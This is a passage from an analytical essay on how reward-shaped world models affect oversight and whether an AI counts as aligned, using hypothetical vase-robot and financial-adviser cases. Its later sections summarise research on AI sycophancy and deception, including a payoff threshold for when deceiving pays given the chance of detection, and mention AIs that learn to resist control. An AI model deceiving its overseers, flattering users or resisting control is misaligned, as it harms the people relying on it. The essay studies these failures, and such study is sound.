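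How much the model leaves out depends on its training. The theorem on general agents implies that an agent with many goals has to keep far more. A large network pretrained on video or text is also unlikely to lose most of that knowledge during brief reward training. The risk is greater with a small, fast copy distilled from it for a single job, because the copy has no room for knowledge that the job doesn't use. An overseer might test a safety rule on the large network and then find that the copy can't represent it.

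Dreamer makes limited inspection possible today. Its decoder turns imagined latent states into pictures, and because training requires those pictures to match real observations, they are better evidence than pictures decoded from MuZero. People can also play inside Dreamer 4's model. In one test, a person tried 16 Minecraft tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and could complete 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the large version of Oasis, a rival model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis often generated structures that nobody had built. An overseer can quickly see such a fault in the pictures, but without a decoder, a similar fault in a latent state might appear only as a bad decision.

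### Accurate but unreadable

Even if the video accurately shows where the boat will go, it doesn't show whether the network has anything that corresponds to a boat. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* gives two reasons for optimism about finding such a representation. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world itself favours certain concepts, so different learners should arrive at similar ones. The other is that many parts of an AI have to read the same world model, which should give its contents a consistent format.

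According to the essay, the evidence is mixed. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model answered accordingly when asked about the tower, but did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. Changing a fact about cheese in general did not change what it said about particular cheeses. Such a model may hold its knowledge in separate pieces that serve different purposes, so an overseer who corrects one piece would leave the others unchanged. The essay predicts that more capable systems will have a unified model, because planning across many domains requires combining facts from all of them. Nobody has tested this prediction.

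Designers can also build a world model to be readable. Balloch's thesis adds a layer in which each number has to represent a named concept, such as whether a mug is in the microwave. On a collection of robot tasks, the layer got these concepts right 91.9% of the time on average. Someone has to list the concepts in advance, though, and if nobody lists the river banks, the layer won't represent them, even if the rest of the model does.

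### Separate only in name

Even when reward is left out of the loss, the goal still shapes the model by affecting which data it is trained on, as in Lambert and colleagues' cartpole tests. DreamerV3 trains on what its policy collects, so its model is best where the policy has found reward. Dreamer 4 learned from people who were paid to play, so its predictions are likely to be best for the things players try to do.

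Yu and colleagues draw a related distinction between predicting what usually happens and predicting what would happen if someone chose a different action. A driving model trained on careful drivers may learn that cars stop at red lights without learning what happens when a car runs one. It would predict the recorded traffic very well, so an overseer who tested it only on such records would trust it too much.

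Separation also has a practical drawback. Wei and colleagues note that developers of automated vehicles often build the traffic forecaster separately from the controller. Each can pass its own tests, yet the two can fail when combined. Decision-aware training arose partly to prevent this, so a designer who separates the model for oversight has to look for such failures in other ways.

### Architectures that separate knowledge from goals

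In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture for autonomous agents that explicitly separates the world model from the objective. One module predicts the world and another, the cost module, scores the predicted states. The agent looks for actions that lead to a low score. LeCun wanted the basic part of the cost module hard-wired, so that learning could not make the agent's behaviour drift toward bad ends. The world model learns by predicting latent encodings, which lets it ignore unpredictable details. A single model can serve many tasks.

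The goal still affects the world model in this proposal. A module called the configurator adjusts the agent's perception and world model to the current task, so that they capture mainly what is relevant to it. This saves effort for the same reason that value-aware losses do, but it also means that an overseer who examines the model during one task may not find what the agent would represent during another.

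Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further in their 2025 proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with an explicit estimate of its uncertainty. They worry that AI systems trained to act for reward or to please people may learn to deceive or to resist control. A system that only tries to explain its observations would have less incentive to distort them. They suggest using it for research and as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

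A guardrail of this kind depends on the model covering whatever could cause harm, including things that no reward ever depended on. People would also have to supply a definition of harm and a threshold, so the goal that the designers kept out of the model would still determine what they use it to predict.

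## An assistant that serves its principal by the light of a reward-shaped model

A world model can stay in use after the reward that shaped it has been replaced. For example, a company might train a robot on one reward and then put it to work for a person who also cares about other things. Even if the robot now aims at exactly what that person wants, it still plans with predictions fitted to the old reward. Whether the robot is misaligned depends on how we define alignment.

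### Motives and outcomes

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He later settled on the name intent alignment for this. His example is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. This assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a harmful side effect, or not know that the person would mind it, and still be aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. Learning more would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned.

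In Christiano's example, an assistant believes that someone likes apples and goes out to buy some, but the person prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to do what the person wants. Philosophers call this reading *de dicto* because it concerns the goal as described. On the *de re* reading, which concerns the thing itself, the assistant would have to be trying to buy oranges to count as aligned.

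Christiano grants that a broader definition would also be defensible. The main alternative, outcome alignment, requires the AI to achieve what its principal wants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, had earlier called a system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and an assistant that keeps buying the wrong fruit is not reliable. Defenders of a broad definition object that the narrow one treats urgent problems, such as helping people understand their own values, as matters of competence. Some also doubt that anyone can distinguish an AI that is wrong about what people want from one that pursues something else.

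Christiano prefers the narrow definition because he thinks the problems it leaves out are much less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. An AI that is trying to help also has a reason to find its mistakes, whereas an AI with other aims may have a reason to hide them.

### Choosing well by the agent's own beliefs

The belief-relative standard turns the idea of good motives into something we can calculate. Let U(o) be a number for how good an outcome o is for the principal, P(o | a) the real probability of that outcome after action a, and P̂(o | a) the probability in the agent's model. An agent meets the standard if it picks

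â = the action a with the largest Σ P̂(o | a) U(o)

The truly best action is

a* = the action a with the largest Σ P(o | a) U(o)

The formulas differ only in whose probabilities they use. Someone who judges by outcomes wants the agent to find a*, or at least come close.

The principal's wishes may also be uncertain, as with the fruit. The agent's model then has to cover them, and asking becomes a possible action. Suppose the right fruit is worth 10 to the principal, the wrong fruit is worth nothing, and asking subtracts 1 for the annoyance. An assistant that is 70% sure apples are the right fruit expects 7 from buying them and 9 from asking first, so it asks. If it is 95% sure, it expects 9.5 from buying and 9 from asking, so it buys. If it is 95% sure but the right fruit is worth 100, it expects 95 from buying and 99 from asking, so it asks. Christiano expects an aligned AI to weigh how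 important the decision is, how confident it is, and how annoying the question would be.

The formula is narrower than his definition, which he calls extremely imprecise. It assumes that a single number can express how good an outcome is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes this, arguing that some human values may have no common measure, and also criticizes expected utility as a standard for AI. However, a different decision rule would not remove the difficulty in the next example, because any rule that looks ahead relies on predictions.

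### A robot whose model has no vase

In a hypothetical case, designers train a household robot to cross rooms quickly, with a reward of −1 per step. In one room, the short route takes one step and breaks a vase, while the long route takes two steps and breaks nothing. The robot's model predicts positions and rewards but has no variable for the vase. The robot then serves a principal whose utility falls by 1 for each step and by 10 if the vase breaks, and the designers replace the planner's old objective with that utility.

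| Route | Training reward, predicted and real | Principal's utility, predicted | Principal's utility, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −1 | −1 | −11 |
| Long | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The robot takes the short route. It meets the belief-relative standard, since −1 is better than −2, but the principal ends up 9 worse off than on the long route. The robot also appears to be aligned by Christiano's definition, under which an aligned assistant may fail to foresee a side effect. He warns against equating what a system is trying to do with the objective that training optimized. Evolution optimized people for reproductive fitness, but people are not motivated to maximize it. So the robot's training for speed does not prove that it still cares only about speed.

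Training does not require the model to represent the vase, which, like the colour of the courier's parcels, never affects the training reward. A model can therefore predict anything about the vase and still be properly value-equivalent. Grimm and colleagues prove this by constructing, for each value such a feature can take, a model that keeps the feature at that value and predicts everything else correctly.

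For the vase, this gives one model in which it is always whole and another in which it is always broken. The planner compares −1 for the short route with −2 for the long route under the first model, and −11 with −12 under the second, so it takes the short route both times. The true model and a model in which only the long route breaks the vase would also have correct values for the training reward, so that reward gives no reason to choose any of these models over the others.

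Tests on the training reward cannot reveal the fault either. The model predicts the reward of every step correctly, so a loss based on reward and value is already zero, and the robot earns the highest possible return. Its exploitability gap, predicted minus actual return, is zero in training reward and −1 − (−11) = 10 in the principal's utility. Testers would have to know that the vase matters to measure the gap in utility.

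Experience won't necessarily correct the model. The robot's camera may record the broken pieces, but if they don't change the reward, nothing in training makes the encoder retain them. If the principal reports the loss and the robot receives −11 where its model predicted −1, the model can learn about vases from further training. But that correction comes only after a vase has been broken, and it works only for harms that someone notices and reports.

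### Why the robot never looks

The robot might be able to compensate for its ignorance by checking before it moves. Suppose it can look for a vase at a cost of 0.1, and suppose for a moment that its model includes vases and puts the chance of one on the short route at q. Its options are then worth:

- Short route without looking: −1 − 10q
- Long route without looking: −2
- Look first, then take the better route: −1.1 − q

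Looking is the best option when q is between about 1.1% and 90%. A robot that saw only a 2% chance of a vase would therefore look, since it would expect −1.12 from looking and −1.2 from driving on. But a robot whose model has no vase acts as if q were 0. It expects −1.1 from looking and −1 from driving on, so it never looks.

More generally, information is worth seeking only if some possible answer would change the choice. If the robot's model gives every such answer zero probability, the robot sees no value in asking. The same gap in the model that leads it to break the vase therefore also keeps it from asking about the vase. Christiano's definition allows for this mistake too, since an aligned AI in his sense may fail to ask a question that it should have asked. The robot can therefore count as aligned despite both its choice and its failure to check. In the fruit example, the assistant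 asked because it already gave some probability to oranges.

### When the agent's best choice is the true best

The vase causes trouble because the training reward leaves out something that the principal cares about. If the training reward is exactly the principal's utility, a false model can be harmless. Write V(π) for the total utility that the principal can really expect from policy π, and V̂(π) for the total in the model. Suppose the model is proper value equivalent for every deterministic policy, so that V̂(π) = V(π) for all of them. Let π* be the truly best deterministic policy and π̂ the one that looks best in the model. Then

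V(π*) = V̂(π*) ≤ V̂(π̂) = V(π̂) ≤ V(π*)

The equalities follow from value equivalence. The first inequality holds because π̂ is the best policy in the model, and the second because π* is the best in reality. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal, and π̂ is as good for the principal as π*. This holds even if the agent's model is wrong about almost everything except the values of policies. The argument is Grimm and colleagues' planning result with the principal's utility in place of the reward.

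When the conditions fail, the principal's loss splits into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The first part is how much the model underrates the best policy, and the last is how much it overrates the chosen one. The middle part is never positive, because the agent chose the policy that looked best. All three are measured in the principal's utility, and in the vase case they sum to 0 + (−1) + 10 = 9. The model has no error in training reward, so accuracy by that measure gives the principal no guarantee.

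Some differences between the training reward and the principal's utility are harmless. If the principal dislikes rain and the robot can do nothing about rain or its effects, rain lowers the utility of every policy by the same amount, and a model that omits weather still ranks the policies correctly.

The conditions are hard to meet in practice. Trained MuZero models did not fully meet them even for their own policies, and a principal's wishes can change after training.

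### The case for calling it a design choice

A model of limited size has to leave things out, and its designers have to choose what. Grimm and colleagues call it hopeless to represent the world in all its complexity. A robot that used its capacity to model the carpet's pattern might crash into the furniture. Reward is a reasonable guide to what matters, and designers who ignored it would still be choosing what to leave out, but with less thought.

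This defends selection in general, but not selecting by one party's criterion and then working for another. A model shaped by the principal's own utility would include the vase, but the robot's model was shaped for someone who wanted short routes.

Defenders can answer that training for accuracy would not have guaranteed that the model represented the vase either. A small network trained to reconstruct images may leave out the vase, as it would a small ball, and breakages, like the pickups in the key-and-door world, may be too rare in the data for it to learn. In either case, the robot would take the short route and break the vase, even though reward played no part in training its model.

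However, a larger network and more data can help with only one of the two faults. A loss for accuracy stays higher than it could be while the model omits the vase, so further training can reduce the error. The reward-shaped loss is already zero, so further training with it does not push the network to learn about vases.

They also respond differently when the objective changes, as with the fine on the courier's north bank. If the engineers add a penalty of 10 for breaking the vase, a planner with an accurate model takes the long route at once. The robot still compares −1 with −2 until someone retrains its model on records that include breakages.

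The argument closest to Christiano's definition is that the robot broke the vase because its model was faulty, not because it had a bad motive. With an accurate model and everything else unchanged, it would take the long route, whereas a robot that cared only about speed would take the short one whatever its model predicted. The difference matters because the robot that cared only about speed might have a reason to hide the broken vase from its principal or to resist a change of objective, and the robot with the faulty model has none.

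But nobody can tell this robot about the vase, since its model has no place for the information. The robot with the accurate model is a different system that someone would have to train. Christiano notes that it is hard to speak of alignment at very low capabilities, for instance if an assistant can't recognize the person it serves. Something similar may be true of an assistant that can't represent what that person cares about. We can say that the robot is trying to do what its principal wants, but for the vase, this doesn't describe anything happening in its planner.

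### The case for calling it misalignment

Without a limit on what the agent may believe, the belief-relative standard rules out no behaviour. If a principal considers some outcome best and another worst, then for any action, however harmful, the agent could have a model in which that action always leads to the best outcome and every other action leads to the worst. By the agent's beliefs, the harmful action would then be the only right one. The agent would act just as one that wants to harm its principal would, yet it would count as aligned.

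Data would soon contradict such an absurd model if training compared the model with everything in the data. But a reward-shaped loss compares only rewards and values, and the robot's model fits all of those. Evidence therefore doesn't place its usual limits on beliefs about things that don't affect reward.

The training reward is also usually a stand-in for what the designers want. They subtracted one point for each step the robot took because steps are easy to count, though they cared about more than time. When the reward leaves something out, an agent with an accurate model is wrong only in its objective. If the model is reward-shaped, the agent's beliefs leave out the same thing, and correcting the objective doesn't fix them.

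Nyrup (2026), in a review of *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, notes that value alignment usually means ensuring that AI systems pursue goals or encode values that match human ones. The robot pursues the right goal, so it meets the first half of that description. Whether it meets the second half is less clear, because a model that tracks steps and omits vases arguably encodes a judgement about what matters.

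The vase model is blind, but optimistic dynamics can also push the agent's beliefs in a particular direction. Consider another constructed case. Designers train a financial adviser on commissions. When it sells a certain fund, it earns a commission of 3 if the fund later rises, because the client buys more, and 1 if the fund falls. Both are equally likely. A model trained to weight outcomes by their return gives a rise the probability

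(0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75

The designers now set the adviser to serve a client who would gain 100 euros from a rise and lose 150 from a fall. The client would actually lose 25 euros on average, but the model predicts an average gain of 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 150 = 37.5 euros. The adviser therefore recommends the fund, which is in the client's interest according to its model. The commission is no longer in the adviser's objective, but it still influences the advice through the model.

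The adviser and the robot need different remedies. Comparing the adviser's forecasts with what the fund actually did would reveal the bias, because the model makes a definite, false prediction. The same test would not work for the robot, because it makes no checkable prediction about vases.

### What an agent believes when a correction undoes the bias

The adviser's designers could keep the optimistic model and correct for it when the adviser chooses. If they weight each outcome by the ratio of its real to its modelled probability, the rise again gets a weight of 0.75 × (0.5 / 0.75) = 0.5, and the adviser advises against the fund. To apply the belief-relative standard to such an adviser, we have to decide whether it believes the probability of a rise is 0.75 or 0.5.

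In MnM's gamble between 10 euros and 1 euro, the real chance of winning is 0.1 and the modelled chance is 0.53. With an exact correction, the agent accepts the gamble only if the safe payoff is below 1.9 euros. Someone who wanted the highest average payoff would do the same if they believed the chance of winning was 0.1, since 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. If we infer the agent's belief from its choices, then, that belief is correct. If we instead take the model's figure as its belief, the agent fails its own standard when it prefers a safe 3 euros, because the gamble would be worth about 5.7.

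VMBPO, which also corrects for its model's bias, chooses the gamble over any safe payoff up to 7.7 euros. It acts as if the chance of winning were 0.74, much lower than the 0.999 in its model but still far from the true chance. A partial correction therefore leaves an agent with a false belief that doesn't appear as a number anywhere in its networks.

Reading beliefs from choices seems right for judging an agent, because its choices are what affect the principal. But we must first settle what the agent values. If it values the logarithm of its payoff, as MnM's objective suggests, the same switching point of 1.9 euros implies that it believes its chance of winning is about 0.28. Choices depend on beliefs and values together, so it can be impossible to tell from the outside whether an agent has bad beliefs or bad values.

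This kind of correction would not save the vase, because it compares real states with predicted ones, and the two agree perfectly if neither includes the vase.

### How a false model can keep bad behaviour stable

A false belief matters less if experience soon removes it. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a theory from economics to study when experience fails to do so. The agent in the paper can represent only a limited set of models. It adopts the one that best fits the results of its own actions, then picks the action that looks best in that model. An action is stable (a Berk-Nash equilibrium) if the data it produces lead the agent to a model in which the same action still looks best.

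They apply this to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users who are wrong. The agent can agree with the user or correct the user, and it wants approval. Users approve of agreement with probability p and of honesty with probability h. The agent assumes that the two probabilities add up to one, so it has a single number θ for agreement and predicts 1 − θ for honesty. If it agrees in a share x of cases, its best-fitting estimate is

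θ = x p + (1 − x)(1 − h)

Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of honesty 90% of the time. An agent that always agrees learns θ = 0.6, concludes that honesty would earn approval only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest learns θ = 0.1 and stays honest. Either habit can therefore persist if it starts out strong enough, and with these numbers the threshold between them is agreeing 80% of the time. If users approve of each behaviour less than half the time, neither habit is stable and the agent switches back and forth. Honesty is the only possible long-run behaviour if users approve of it more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. An agent with accurate estimates would be honest whenever honesty earned more approval than agreement.

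In a second application, the agent chooses between an honest action with a payoff of 10 and a deceptive one that pays 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone detects it. Deception is worth it only if the chance of detection is below

(100 − 10) / (100 − (−100)) = 0.45

Suppose the real chance of detection is 0.9, so deception is worth −80 on average, but the agent can't represent any chance above 0.1. However often it is caught, its best-fitting estimate stays at 0.1, so it expects 80 from deceiving and continues. If every chance it can represent is above 0.45, it is always honest. If some are above 0.45 and others below, honesty is stable, but only because an honest agent collects no data about detection. Deception never becomes stable in this case, but Xu and colleagues show that some belief the agent could hold would still justify it.

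The vase robot fits the second application. Its critical chance of breakage is (−1 − (−2)) / (−1 − (−11)) = 0.1, but its model can only predict a chance of zero, so it keeps taking the short route however many vases it breaks.

But the theory does not explain where such models come from. Xu and colleagues' agents learn by fitting the data as well as their limited models allow, which is closer to maximum likelihood than to reward-shaped training. Their deceptive agent is stuck because it can't represent the truth. The vase robot's network might have enough capacity to represent a vase and fail to do so only because of its loss, in which case a different loss could fix this. The sycophantic agent's model is also wrong about the reward the agent pursues. A model with the correct value for both habits would lead the agent to honesty, so value equivalence avoids this trap.

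The agents in the theory also don't serve a principal. One seeks approval and the other a payoff for deception, so either might act against the people it works for even if its beliefs were true. Both applications have only two actions and one uncertain number, and an agent with more options might discover its mistake in some other way.

Xu and colleagues also ran experiments with language models from six families. In the sycophancy test, the model repeatedly chose whether to agree with a false claim, such as that the earth is flat. The prompt included the results of its last ten choices. They varied both approval rates over a 10 × 10 grid. The models were reliably honest where the theory predicted it, often got stuck in agreement where both rates were high, and kept switching where both were low. These results match the theory, but a simple habit of repeating whatever just earned approval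 and switching after a failure would produce much the same patterns.

The deception test is weaker evidence about beliefs, because the researchers wrote the beliefs into the prompts. They told the overconfident agent that it put the risk of being caught below 10% and rarely updated this belief, even after failures. It chose the deceptive action almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain. The pessimistic agent, told to expect a risk above 90% and to put safety first, almost never chose it. The results show that language models can hold on to a belief given in their instructions despite contrary evidence, but not that training, with or without reward, gives them such beliefs.

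### Repairs to the definition

One way to keep intent alignment without excusing the vase robot is to call an agent aligned only if its choice is best by its beliefs and those beliefs come from training directed at truth. The robot and the uncorrected adviser would both fail this test, but so would the agent in the harmless case, whose false model serves its principal perfectly. A robot that missed the vase because its training for accuracy had too little data would pass. The test is also hard to apply to the many agents that combine losses for accuracy and reward.

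A better version of the requirement would concern whose interests shaped the model. Training that gives most weight to what the principal cares about is also goal-directed, but it leaves errors mainly where they matter little to the principal. The requirement then becomes the first condition of the harmless case, that the shaping reward match the principal's utility. This condition is no easier to meet for a model than for an objective, and nobody can fully meet it in advance for a principal whose wishes change. Designers who can't write down those wishes have a reason to prefer an accurate model, since it at least doesn't repeat the omissions in their reward, and an overseer has a better chance of finding those omissions by inspecting the model.

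Another repair is a duty to inquire. If a driver hits a cyclist because he never looked, people rarely accept his belief that the road was clear as an excuse. The rule for when to look has to come from outside the model, because the vase robot's own estimate of the value of looking is always too low. For example, designers could require the robot to check whenever an instruction mentions something for which its model has no variable. Or, in every unfamiliar room, they could assign a small probability to an action causing some harm the model leaves out. With the numbers in the vase case, a probability of 2% would be enough to make the robot look.

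At 0.1 per look, a robot that follows this rule and checks a hundred empty rooms loses as much as one vase is worth. With the same numbers, checking is worthwhile if a vase is in the way more than about once in 90 rooms, and the designers have to estimate that frequency. The robot must also recognize a vase when it looks, and the reward that shaped its model gave it no incentive to learn how. Asking the principal avoids this difficulty, because the principal can answer "take the long route" without teaching the robot what a vase is.

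Xu and colleagues propose the stricter remedy of designing the agent so that it can't represent beliefs that would justify harm. A module that estimates risk might be unable to output a value below some floor. If the robot could never put the chance of breaking something at less than 0.2, it would value the short route at −3 or lower and, unless it could look first, always take the long one. This gives the robot another deliberately false belief, this time in the principal's favour, and wastes a step in every empty room. The designers also have to know which harm needs a floor, and if they know that, they could include the vase in the reward.

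Their definition of safety is more useful than this remedy for judging agents. They call a system safe only if it could never learn beliefs that would justify a harmful action. The vase robot passes the belief-relative test but fails this one, because this one covers the robot's beliefs as well as its choice. The test is demanding because someone has to work out every belief the system might learn, and Xu and colleagues do this only for agents with one uncertain number.

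The remaining option is to keep Christiano's definition and judge the designer separately. The robot is then an aligned assistant with a bad model, and the fault lies with whoever trained the model on steps alone and put it in a house with vases. People treat faulty instruments the same way, and the criticism goes to someone who could have acted differently. This option also allows the blame to differ when the robot is the same. If a designer built the robot for empty warehouses, the design was sound, and the fault lies with whoever moved it into a home.

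But if we judge the designer by the same belief-relative standard, the designer can be excused too. They may have sincerely believed that only steps mattered, and then the vase is broken although everyone involved was trying to do what the principal wanted. Christiano's list of innocent mistakes includes an aligned assistant that builds an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. A belief-relative standard therefore needs to include a duty to inquire for designers as well. Designers can fulfil it better than the robot can, because they can find out that the house has vases and test the robot on the principal's utility before handing it over.
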